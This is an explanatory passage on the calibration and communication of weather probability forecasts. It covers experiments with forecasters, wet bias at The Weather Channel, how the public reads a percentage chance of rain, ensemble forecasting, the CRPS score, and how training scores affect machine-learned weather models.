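Forecasters reported shading their probabilities, but those probabilities still did well when researchers checked them. Two experiments from the winter of 1972–73 are especially useful because each tested a kind of forecast that the participants did not normally issue.

At St. Louis, 14 forecasters gave probabilities for rain at a typical point in the metropolitan area and for rain somewhere in it. Winkler and Murphy checked these against 20 rain gauges. At Denver, two forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 50 or 75 percent chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) gives the Denver results.

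| Forecast | Number | Stated probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis: rain at a point | 771 | 22.9% on average | 22.7% |
| St. Louis: rain somewhere in the area | 771 | 24.0% on average | 33.2% |
| Denver: temperature within the narrower range | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Denver: temperature within the wider range | 132 | 75% | 73% |

The point forecasts also agreed closely with the outcomes when Winkler and Murphy compared them at each stated probability. This is a stronger test of calibration than matching averages, since errors at high and low probabilities can cancel in an average. The forecasters set low probabilities a little too high and high ones a little too low. The Denver sample is small, so its result is less certain. If each of the 132 ranges had a 50 percent chance of containing the outcome, the share that did could easily fall anywhere from about 42 to 58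 percent through luck.

*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) used routine forecasts as well as experiments, and concluded that weather forecasters could produce reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

### Practice, guidance or feedback

The St. Louis results look like strong evidence that practice makes forecasts more accurate. When the same people considered the same storms at the same moment, their forecasts were accurate for the event they forecast every day but 9 points too low for the unfamiliar one.

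But the forecasters may have misunderstood the unfamiliar event, rain somewhere in the area. Rain at any gauge is rain in the area, so the area probability can't be lower than the probability at any gauge. The forecasters made it lower on 59 occasions. On 689 they made it equal to the highest probability they had given for any of five gauges, which is right only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that gauge. In an earlier account, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) also suspected that forecasters misunderstood the area probability.

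The Denver results suggest that forecasters need little practice with probabilities if they know the event well. The forecasters there had been forecasting temperatures for years, but the Service did not attach probabilities to temperature ranges. After written instructions and a few trial runs, their ranges were about right. The forecasters in the Philadelphia experiment of 1963–65 were also well calibrated before the national program existed.

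A later test, by a forecaster with much more experience of rain probabilities, supports the idea that familiarity with the event matters. Wayne Sangster, who had worked with the national program since it began, made experimental forecasts for 30 stations in the central United States in the winter of 1985–86 (Sangster and Manker, 1986, *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*). Some were for a trace of precipitation or more, an event for which he had never given probabilities. When he gave this a 40 percent chance for the following night, it happened 58 percent of the time. When he gave a 40 percent chance of at least 0.04 inch, which is closer to the usual threshold of 0.01 inch, it happened 36 percent of the time. He had typically set the trace probability 20 points above the 0.04-inch probability, which was too small a gap.

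Statistical guidance is another possible explanation, because by the 1980s a forecaster could be fairly well calibrated just by copying it. In Sangster's sample, precipitation fell 11.5 percent of the time when the guidance gave a 10 percent chance, and 36 percent of the time when it gave a 30 percent chance. But such guidance can't explain the Philadelphia results, because those forecasters relied on their own judgment.

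The effect of feedback is the hardest to isolate because the St. Louis and Denver experiments had no comparison group of forecasters who never saw their scores. Together, the results support the conclusion that experienced forecasters are well calibrated about clearly defined events they know well, but they do not show how much of that ability came from being scored.

### The 1986 critique

Sangster and Michael Manker, his colleague at the Service's Central Region headquarters in Kansas City, doubted that forecasters could learn much from their scores in any case. In a paper offered for discussion and not as official policy, they pointed out that forecasters need many forecasts of the same probability, such as 40 percent, for the same period ahead to judge their own performance. The Service allowed 12 or 13 different probabilities, which left few forecasts at each.

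If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says "40 percent" 25 times, the share of those forecasts followed by rain could easily be anywhere from about 21 to 59 percent by luck alone. Narrowing that range to 10 points on either side of 40 takes more than 90 forecasts at that probability.

Sangster and Manker also wanted feedback to show when a forecaster was right to depart from the guidance. For each pair of probabilities, such as 30 percent from the guidance and 50 percent from the forecaster, it would show how often it rained and which forecast had the better Brier score. With 12 possible probabilities for each, a table of these results would need 144 cells. They proposed using only 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, which would cut the table to 36 cells.

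This reduced accuracy only slightly. When they compared two versions of the guidance, the one with 12 probabilities had a Brier score only 0.9 percent better for "tonight", 0.4 percent better for "tomorrow" and 1.6 percent better for "tomorrow night". They later decided to restore the 20 percent value, because it was close to the usual frequency of rain and forecasters needed finer choices in that range.

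Even in the smaller table, 13 of the 36 cells were empty, although Sangster made about 1,850 forecasts for "tonight". Another cell held only five forecasts, for which the guidance gave a 90 percent chance of rain and Sangster gave 50 percent. It rained on one of the five occasions. The guidance's total squared error on those forecasts was 4 × 0.81 + 0.01 = 3.25, and his was 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. That 2-point difference was almost a fifth of his total lead over the guidance, 10.46 points. A forecaster with far fewer forecasts could learn very little from such a table.

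The threshold of 0.01 inch caused another problem. Many winter snowfalls in the region came close to it, so a few flakes could decide whether a forecast scored well or badly. Forecasters at one northern office told Sangster that they had little skill at separating a trace from about 0.01 inch, so in those cases they went along with the guidance instead of trying to beat it. Sangster and Manker thought it was demoralizing for forecasters to depart from the guidance and then lose a borderline case. They also wondered whether forecasters might nudge observers into recording a trace as 0.01 inch, or the reverse, but gave no example.

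They proposed raising the main threshold to 0.04 inch. This would have cut the number of borderline cases in one winter's 2,520 observations from 133 to about 48, using a definition of "borderline" that they admitted was arbitrary.

### Wet bias on The Weather Channel

Commercial forecasters had different incentives. Their best-known fault is wet bias, a tendency to overstate the chance of rain. Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, gives the usual explanation, which is that people notice when rain falls after a dry forecast. They presumably mind much less when a forecast of rain is followed by a dry day. A company that wants to keep its audience therefore has a reason to overstate the risk.

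The most detailed evidence comes from The Weather Channel, whose cable network then reached more than 87 million American households. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, copied forecasts from its website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They compared 169,163 of them, for 42 places and up to nine days ahead, with official rain records. When the website gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time. The bias was much stronger in the warmer half of the year:

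| Same-day forecasts | Average stated chance | Observed frequency | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to March | 21.0% | 18.1% | 2.9 points |
| April to September | 26.2% | 17.6% | 8.6 points |
| All year | 23.2% | 18.0% | 5.2 points |

Part of the same-day figure may come from the method. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts in mid-morning and did not count rain that had already fallen, while the published probability may still have covered the whole day. But next-day forecasts did not have this problem, and they also overstated the chance of rain, by 3.4 points.

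Same-day forecasts still improved on climatology by 44 percent in the cooler months and 22.5 percent in the warmer ones. Bickel and Kim cite an earlier study by Murphy and Winkler in which the National Weather Service's figures were 57 and 37 percent. The two studies covered different years and places, so the comparison is only rough.

The seasonal pattern fits the commercial explanation, because unexpected rain spoils more plans in summer. The pattern across probabilities fits it less well. Suppose that an audience weighs errors on rainy days *k* times as heavily as errors on dry days. If the true chance of rain is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* expects this penalty:

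kq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

It is lowest when:

p = kq/(kq + 1 − q)

Saying 20 percent when the chance is 5.5 percent is the best choice only if *k* is about 4.3. An audience with that *k* would also push a forecaster who believed the chance was 50 percent to say 81 percent. Catering to such an audience would therefore have distorted the middle of the scale too, but Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts from 40 to 90 percent were well calibrated.

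Bickel and Kim give a more mundane explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited descriptions rather than probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probabilities as little as possible to match. Any probability up to 29 percent counted as dry, so the software apparently treated low values as nearly equivalent. This would explain why the errors were concentrated at low probabilities.

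Forecasts for more than six days ahead, which people rarely edited, had other faults. At nine days, the website showed a 60 percent chance of rain 2,306 times and a 50 percent chance only 105 times. Whatever chance it showed, it rained between 12 and 32 percent of the time. At eight days, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 5.2 percentage points, so human forecasters trying to please viewers can't have been the only source of wet bias.

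Evidence about other broadcasters is mixed. In 1988, Driscoll compared televised forecasts with those of the National Weather Service at a few American sites. According to *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, he found little difference in the accuracy of their rain probabilities up to 36 hours ahead. The television forecasts could still have had a wet bias, because a moderate bias barely changes the Brier score. Saying 20 percent when the chance of rain is 5.5 percent adds only 0.02 to the expected score.

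The Weather Channel's bias later changed. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and another company, CustomWeather, starting in November 2008. *TWC West* (Bickel and colleagues, 2011) gives The Weather Channel's results for a region that includes California and Nevada, based on 193,845 forecasts. Rain followed 16 percent of the "20 percent" forecasts, 34 percent of the "30 percent" ones and 48 percent of the "40 percent" ones, so the last two slightly understated the risk. These figures suggest that the company's low probabilities had become much more trustworthy in that region, but they cover only one part of the country and combine same-day forecasts with longer-range ones, so they don't prove that it had fixed its same-day forecasts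 nationwide.

Such changes weaken the common defense that regular users learn to correct for biased probabilities. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, calls this dangerous because the provider may notice the bias too and remove it. A Californian who had learned to read "20 percent" as 5 percent would have been badly misled once the bias was removed.

Commercial forecasters have since begun to advertise their scores. AccuWeather's *Analysis of Combined One to Five Day Out Global Temperature Probability* (2020) ranks the company first among five providers for rain probabilities on both the Brier score and average absolute error, though only the Brier score is a proper score.

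## Whether the public understood a 30 percent chance of rain

Many of the forecasters surveyed in 1972 adjusted their probabilities to account for how they thought the public would read them. Some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages from public forecasts. Several studies had found that many people didn't know "the probability of precipitation today is 30%" meant a 30% chance of measurable rain at one location during a stated period. These meteorologists argued that people who misread the number rarely got its intended benefit.

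Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found two gaps in this argument. As far as they knew, none of the studies had asked people what the older worded forecasts meant. The critics had also failed to separate two mistakes. A person can misread the event, for example by thinking the forecast refers to rain anywhere in the area, or misread the probability, for example by thinking 20 percent means it will stay dry. Replacing "30 percent" with "likely" doesn't fix the first mistake, because the word leaves the event just as undefined.

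### The Eugene study

In May 1979 the researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's campus newspaper. Most were students. Two questions asked what event a forecast referred to, one for a 30 percent forecast and the other for "precipitation is likely today":

| Event chosen | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of "likely" |
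|---|---|---|
| Rain at any one point in the area (correct) | 39% | 28% |
| Rain somewhere in the area | 56% | 44% |
| Another answer, about how long or how widely it would rain | 5% | 28% |

People did somewhat better with the number, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sixteen people identified the event correctly only when they saw the number, and eight only when they saw the word. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that numbers clarify the event, but it doesn't support the idea that they obscure it either.

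People understood the probability itself much better. Ninety percent chose the right meaning for an 80 percent forecast. For about half of the respondents, the correct option repeated "80% chance of precipitation", so the question tested little. The others had to recognize the same forecast as a 20 percent chance of no precipitation, and 87 percent of them did.

On a harder question, about a 20 percent forecast, 65 percent of respondents chose the correct answer, that the odds against rain were 8 to 2. Another 21 percent thought it would rain on exactly 2 of 10 similar occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". Two-thirds of the sample said a numerical chance would be more useful to them than the alternatives, while a quarter preferred words.

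The forecasters surveyed in 1972 had also disagreed about which event the probability referred to. Mistaking the event can matter where rain is patchy. Given the rainfall recorded in the St. Louis experiment, a resident who took a 30 percent forecast to mean rain somewhere in the area, and allowed for the patchiness, would put the chance of rain at home at only about 20 percent, though probably few people make that adjustment.

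Murphy and colleagues recommended keeping the percentages and teaching the public what event the percentages referred to. They also admitted that their sample did not represent any particular population, and asked for a national survey.

### Five cities

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) studied the question again with a larger and more varied sample in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*. In the fall of 2002 they asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" meant. They chose cities with different experience of rain probabilities. The mass media had reported them since 1965 in New York, 1975 in Amsterdam and the late 1980s in Berlin. In Milan only websites gave them, and the Greek mass media didn't. People could choose rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. The researchers counted the last answer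 as correct.

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most popular answer in those cities was that it would rain 30 percent of the time. This mistake is worse than the common one in Eugene because it treats rain as certain.

People learned little from exposure to the forecasts. Except in New York, people in cities with longer experience of them did no better than those in the other cities. The share of a person's life spent with rain probabilities had a correlation of only 0.2 with choosing the correct answer, so it accounted for about 4 percent of the variation.

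Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website described a 30 to 70 percent chance of rain as both "possible" and "in some places", which mixes up how likely rain is with how much of the country will get it.

Gigerenzer and colleagues agreed with Murphy and colleagues that most people understand the probability itself, but disagreed about what people were missing. Gigerenzer's group thought the forecast lacked a reference class, the set of cases to which the 30 percent applies. They proposed adding that when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. This wording is slightly wrong for American forecasts, which give the chance of measurable rain, because a trace is too little to count as measurable.

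The two explanations are compatible. "Days like tomorrow" supplies a reference class but leaves open where the rain has to fall, so the New Yorkers who chose it may have been just as divided between a point and an area as the people in Eugene. The format of the questions probably mattered too. In Eugene, only about 3 percent of people chose the time answer for the 30 percent forecast, and about 3 percent chose the region answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest this may be because most respondents there were students, or because the two popular options were longer and more carefully worded.

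Researchers do not agree on the correct answer. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 327 studies with support from the National Weather Service. It describes the generally accepted meaning as rain "somewhere in the forecast area" on the stated percentage of days like today, which is the answer that the Eugene study marked wrong. It also reports an experiment in which Juanchich and Sirota offered a different correct answer, that the stated percentage of weather simulations predict rain in the area. The vast majority of people then answered correctly.

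Survey results therefore depend heavily on the options researchers offer, and a low score doesn't prove that a forecast is useless. This caution also applies to later surveys. Psychologist Susan Joslyn found that only about half of the population knew what a 20 percent chance of rain meant, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). In a German survey described in Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020), one-fifth of respondents chose the "days" meaning of a 30 percent chance of rain in Berlin.

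The five-city survey also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be for people to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56 percent for those who chose the "days" meaning, 54 percent for "time" and 51 percent for "region". People who misread the forecast would apparently have acted on it in almost the same way as everyone else.

### Decisions about icy roads

A better test of a forecast's usefulness is whether people make better decisions with it. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports such a test, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in detail.

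Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each day they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty. As with the builder and the event organizer, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17 percent. A student who decided well could earn roughly $5 to $10 in real money.

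The first experiment had 304 students and covered 120 simulated days. One group saw only the forecast temperature. The other groups also saw either the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice on whether to salt, based on the 17 percent threshold. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the days and 6.5°F on the other half.

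The table gives the results for students who started with the more accurate forecasts. The extra cost is how much more their decisions cost per day, on average, than the best possible decisions. LeClerc calculated it from the true chances of freezing, so a lucky gamble did not reduce it.

| What students saw | Extra cost, more accurate forecasts | Extra cost, less accurate forecasts | Average trust (1 to 5) |
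|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Stating the chance of freezing reduced the extra cost by roughly a third, and the percentage and the frequency worked about equally well. One reason this helped is that both gave information the temperature did not. When forecasts are less accurate, a forecast of 34°F carries a higher risk of freezing, so the manager should be more willing to salt.

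LeClerc compared matching days from the two halves on which salting was the right choice. When accuracy fell, students whose forecasts included a probability salted on 72 percent of these days, up from 64 percent. Students whose forecasts gave no probability salted on 58 percent, down from 63 percent. This second group had presumably lost confidence in the forecasts just when they had more reason to take precautions.

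The evidence is weaker for LeClerc's claim that stating the chance protects trust when forecasts go wrong. Students who saw a chance trusted the forecasts more on average, but trust fell in every group when accuracy fell, and it did not fall significantly less among those students. Among students who started with the less accurate forecasts, those who saw a chance did not make significantly better decisions or trust the forecasts significantly more, even after the forecasts improved. Stating a probability may therefore do little to help a forecaster whose early forecasts were poor.

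Students also acted too rarely on low probabilities. When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 percent, students who were shown the chance salted less often than those who weren't. Among those who later described a cutoff for salting, the average was 31 percent in the percentage group and 27 days in 100 in the frequency group. Only 2 of the 155 students in these groups mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. An earlier version of the experiment, by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, had also found that stating the chance didn't help when it was low but still high enough to call for action. This is a serious weakness for severe weather, where even a small chance can justify an evacuation.

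Students given advice on when to salt followed it for an average of only three days before abandoning it. Over the 60 days with more accurate forecasts, the advice was to salt on 42 days, and the temperature fell to freezing on only 17 of those. The advice was sound given the size of the penalty, but it looked wrong on the other 25 days. In a second experiment, with 169 students, explaining the reasoning behind the advice did not significantly increase trust or reduce the average cost of decisions.

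The third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with a stated chance. The expected cost was $1,034 a day when the chance was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, compared with $1,121 for the temperature alone. LeClerc concluded that the combination worked best. But no group in this experiment saw the chance without the advice, so the result doesn't show how much the advice added.

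The participants were psychology students with an average age of about 19, so the results may not generalize. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) draws on a wider body of work and reports that people do not need higher education to benefit from numerical probabilities.

### Numbers, words or both

Other experiments had similar results. Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies and found that nearly all the relevant ones showed better decisions, more trust or better understanding when people saw a probability instead of a single predicted outcome. They cite 15 studies for this, and Joslyn is an author of at least eight. The conclusion is well supported, but the evidence is less independent than the size of the review might suggest.

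Words alone work less well because people interpret them so differently. Even the same person can interpret a phrase differently depending on how serious the event is. In an example from the review, someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5 percent will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15 percent.

Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number next to words like "possible", as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance)". People generally prefer both, and the words help those who are less comfortable with numbers. When it is especially important that people understand the probability, the reviewers advise giving the number first or by itself. They found no consistent advantage for percentages or frequencies, but recommend percentages where possible.

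They also recommend stating the reference class. In their example, a 2 percent chance of tornadoes means that a tornado will occur within 25 miles of the reader on 1 in 50 days like today. This explanation defines both the event and the set of days, which addresses the two problems the earlier surveys identified. General disclaimers are less helpful. The review warns that telling people nobody can ever know for sure what will happen may reduce their trust in a forecast.

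The reviewers gave high ratings to studies comparing probabilities with single predictions and low ratings to research on word choice. Experiments on numerical formats were better at establishing cause and effect, but their participants rarely represented the American population. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found a similar limit in a review of earlier reviews on communicating risk. Most of those earlier reviews concerned health, and there was a bias toward North America and Europe.

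Weather services have been slow to act on these findings. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), whose lead author works at the German weather service, wrote that probability forecasts still rarely reached outside users, partly because of worries about explaining them to the public. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for Britain's Met Office, Mylne (2023) concluded that such worries should not stop services from issuing probability forecasts to the public. The review also suggests saying "30% chance" instead of "30% probability", which sounds mathematical and puts some people off.

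In February 2026 the Met Office publicized papers by Mylne that make the same case. According to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, the common assumption that people can't understand probability forecasts "is wrong". Mylne's 2023 review relies heavily on the work of Ripberger and colleagues, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

The Met Office page also shows new ways to display the chance of rain, including a set of ten weather symbols in which three rain symbols mean a 30 percent chance. Similar displays are common in medicine, and many studies have found that they help people understand risks. Ripberger and colleagues want more research on these displays and on how people judge unlikely but dangerous events. Students in the salting experiments handled that kind of risk worst.

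## Ensemble forecasts and the scores that came with them

In the 1960s, Weather Bureau forecasters estimated the probability of rain using their own judgment. Weather services now rely increasingly on ensemble forecasts. A computer runs a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is. If it rains at a place in 15 of 50 runs, the simplest estimate of the chance of rain there is 30 percent.

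The starting points differ because observations never give the exact state of the atmosphere. Small initial errors grow as the model runs, much faster on some days than on others, and a single run does not show how fast they will grow that day. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, a history of the ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Palmer (2018) gives the example of the great storm of October 1987 in southern England. Forecasters failed to predict it even hours ahead, a range at which their forecasts were usually good.

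### From Epstein's proposal to daily use

Edward Epstein, who had earlier worked out how far to trust the Bureau's rain probabilities, described the method in 1969. He suggested drawing starting points at random, with more likely states of the atmosphere drawn more often, running the model from each, and averaging the results. Wilks was surprised to find this procedure when he reread the paper, because Epstein had used it only to check another method that calculated the averages and variances directly.

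In November 1985, Palmer and colleagues at Britain's Met Office started what he believes was the first real-time ensemble from a numerical weather model. It combined seven runs, begun 12 hours apart, into a forecast for the coming month. The idea met little resistance there because the monthly forecasters already used statistical methods that produced probabilities.

Forecasters working a few days ahead were used to a single prediction. At ECMWF, which supplies forecasts to its member states' weather services, critics wanted to use the computing power to improve that prediction. ECMWF still began running an ensemble operationally in late 1992, and the US National Meteorological Center introduced one at about the same time. Palmer's boss told member states that their forecasters should "use it or lose it", and for years Palmer worried that ECMWF would close the program. He stopped worrying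 only in 2014, when speaker after speaker at a conference in Montreal treated ensembles as routine.

### Why ensembles tend to be overconfident

An ensemble is overconfident if its runs differ less from each other than from the weather that follows. One check is to compare the spread of the runs with the typical error of their average; the two should be about equal. Another is to rank the outcome among the runs. With 50 runs, the outcome has 51 possible positions, all equally likely in a good ensemble, so it should fall outside the range of the runs 2/51, or about 4 percent, of the time.

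Early ensembles had too little spread partly because models can smooth away small disturbances, as happened when ECMWF's Tony Hollingsworth added random noise to a forecast's starting point. ECMWF therefore searched for the disturbances that would grow fastest over the first two days. The American center let a disturbance grow in the model, shrank it back and repeated the process, which also picks out growing disturbances.

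The other cause was that all the runs shared the same model and therefore the same faults. In the tropics, ECMWF's first ensembles had far too little spread by the third day. Larger initial disturbances would have made the early forecast too uncertain, so Palmer and Martin Miller added random variation to the model's approximations of clouds and other small-scale processes. In 2016, ECMWF's spread matched its errors well on a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, while the British and American ensembles still had too little spread.

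Forecasters can also correct the results statistically. If past forecasts were too cold or their runs too close together, they can warm the new runs or spread them out. Haiden, Richardson and colleagues explain in *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores* that, for forecasts several weeks ahead, ECMWF runs its current model on dates from the previous 18 to 20 years and expresses each new forecast as a departure from what the model usually predicts. This removes the model's average bias but, like relabeling Finley's tornado forecasts, adds no resolution.

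### How far the ensemble has become the main product

In 2018 Palmer hoped that forecasting centers would drop the single high-resolution forecast they ran beside the ensemble. ECMWF has since merged the two. In June 2023 it refined the ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 kilometers, matching the single forecast. In November 2024 it made the single forecast identical to the ensemble's control run, which starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere with no added disturbance. ECMWF (2026) announced on May 12 that it had removed the duplicate. ECMWF's user guide *Medium Range Ensemble* now lists the single forecast's old name, HRES, as obsolete.

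The single forecast is now one member of the ensemble, and users can still view it alone. ECMWF also issues a separate single forecast from a machine-learned model. Other centers run global ensembles but still exchange scores for single forecasts, so the change is less complete across the field than at ECMWF.

### A score for temperatures and other quantities

The Brier score can grade the chance of rain because there are only two outcomes. Temperature can take any value, but it can be turned into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will be at most 18 degrees or at most 19. An ensemble gives a probability for each question. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores across every possible threshold. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, write it as:

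CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here *F(z)* is the stated probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and *y* is the observed temperature. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the observed temperature was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The result is in degrees, and lower is better.

Suppose that three runs predict 18, 20 and 22°C, and the temperature turns out to be 23°C. For thresholds between 18 and 20, one of the three runs says that the temperature will be at or below the threshold. Between 20 and 22, two runs do, and between 22 and 23, all three do. All of them are wrong, so:

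CRPS = 2 × (1/3)² + 2 × (2/3)² + 1 × 1² = 2.11 degrees

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for ensembles. It takes the average distance between the runs and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. In the example, this is 3 − 0.89 = 2.11. If all the runs agree, the second part is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error.

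| Three runs | CRPS if it is 20°C | CRPS if it is 23°C |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| 14, 20, 26 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a proper score for the whole range of outcomes, as the Brier score is for a single event. A moderate ensemble spread makes the score slightly worse when the middle run is right and improves it when the middle run is wrong. The widest ensemble scores worse than the moderate one in both cases.

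### Shared scores and rival centers

In 2010 a committee of ECMWF's member states endorsed a set of headline scores for tracking the center's progress. ECMWF lists two as primary. One measures how many days ahead the single forecast of large-scale pressure patterns remains useful, and the other uses the CRPS to measure the same for the ensemble's forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometers up. A later addition is the share of five-day forecasts of near-ground temperature with a CRPS above 5 degrees. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share fell from about 7 to 3 percent over 20 years.

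The count of large errors is easy to understand, but it is not a proper score. Suppose a forecaster thinks −12 and +12 degrees are equally likely. An honest forecast has a CRPS of 6 degrees whichever happens, so it always counts as a large error. Forecasting only one of the two temperatures avoids a large error half the time. Such a wide split is rare, and ECMWF also tracks the average CRPS, so the flaw probably does little harm. The committee's advisers also asked ECMWF to report reliability and resolution separately.

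Centers also compare their results internationally. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines standard scores and has designated lead centers to collect them. The Japan Meteorological Agency collects scores for ensembles, and ECMWF has done so for single forecasts since 2011. Under a 2016 draft of the WMO manual, centers producing global ensembles "shall" make their verification statistics available, but the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System* notes that some centers' results are still missing.

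The comparison still gives member states a way to question a center that is ahead overall. In October 2025 the committee congratulated ECMWF on increasing its lead in forecasts of the upper atmosphere, but noted that it did not lead on every measure near the ground, especially for rain in the first few days of a forecast. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the committee also found ECMWF had narrowed the gap in temperature forecasts after its November 2024 upgrade, when it began using more temperature readings from weather stations.

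That sequence doesn't prove that the comparison prompted the upgrade. The evidence is more direct for ocean waves. ECMWF says the exchange lets it see at once where its forecasts are weaker than others', which helps it decide what to improve.

Shared scores can also favor smoother forecasts over better ones. In the tropics, a center can lower its squared error by smoothing its maps, particularly if it checks its forecasts against its own equally smooth estimate of the weather. ECMWF did not lead in two-day forecasts of low-level tropical winds when each center checked against its own estimate, but it had the smallest overall error when they all checked against observations.

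### How the training score changed machine-learned forecasts

Machine-learned weather models are a more direct test of a score's effect, because training adjusts a model to improve its score. The first generation learned from decades of past weather by minimizing squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, bringing a wind of 40 miles per hour, or miss it, leaving no wind. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of 400 either way. A forecast of 40 has an average squared error of 800, because it is right half the time and off by 40 the other half. Squared error therefore favors a forecast of 20, even though the wind will be either 0 or 40.

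Across a map, this blurs storms. The blur can be a good estimate of the average outcome, but it hides the possibilities that people need to prepare for. The CRPS, on which lower scores are better, instead rewards an ensemble for showing those possibilities. If the outcome will be either 0 or 40, two runs of 20 score 20 in both cases, while one run of 0 and one of 40 score 10.

Lang and colleagues at ECMWF tested this by training a version of their machine-learned model, AIFS, on a variant of the CRPS. This version receives random noise, so each run gives a different forecast. During training it produces two or four runs, because a single run would have no spread to score. Over a ten-day forecast, it kept small-scale detail that the version trained on squared error lost. The two had largely the same design, but the CRPS version also had a new feature to stop errors from building up, so the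 score wasn't the only difference.

The choice of CRPS formula mattered too. The ordinary version penalizes small ensembles merely for being small. With the usual correction, if every run but one matches the outcome exactly, the last can be wrong by any amount without affecting the score. Training used only two runs, so one of them could have ended up far from the outcome without penalty. Lang and colleagues prevented this by combining 95 percent of the corrected score with 5 percent of the ordinary one.

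Lang and colleagues also gave less weight to errors higher in the atmosphere, where their forecasts were often worse than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They believe the weighting caused this problem, which was more pronounced in the version that set no minimum weight.

Google DeepMind took another approach with GenCast, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible weather map. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared its 50-run ensembles with ECMWF's for 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. They left out rain because they doubted the quality of the data. They also made an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier model trained on squared error, by varying its starting conditions. That ensemble beat ECMWF's on only 27 percent of the combinations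 and was consistently overconfident. GenCast was not trained on the CRPS, so its success supports training models to learn the whole distribution rather than training them on that particular score.

GenCast's probabilities were also more useful for some decisions. Price and colleagues considered a heat wave of a kind that occurs about once in seven years, and set the cost of preparing at one-twentieth of the loss from being unprepared. Preparing is then worthwhile when the chance of a heat wave is above 5 percent, as with the builder's concrete. For forecasts one day ahead, GenCast provided 1.9 times as much of the possible benefit as ECMWF's ensemble.

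Both approaches are now in regular use. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which describes GenCast's successor, reports that GenCast's forecasts are publicly available as WeatherNext Gen. ECMWF put its own 51-run ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on July 1, 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and released a second version in May 2026. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's machine-learned forecasts in 2025 typically had errors 5 to 15 percent smaller than its physics-based forecasts did.

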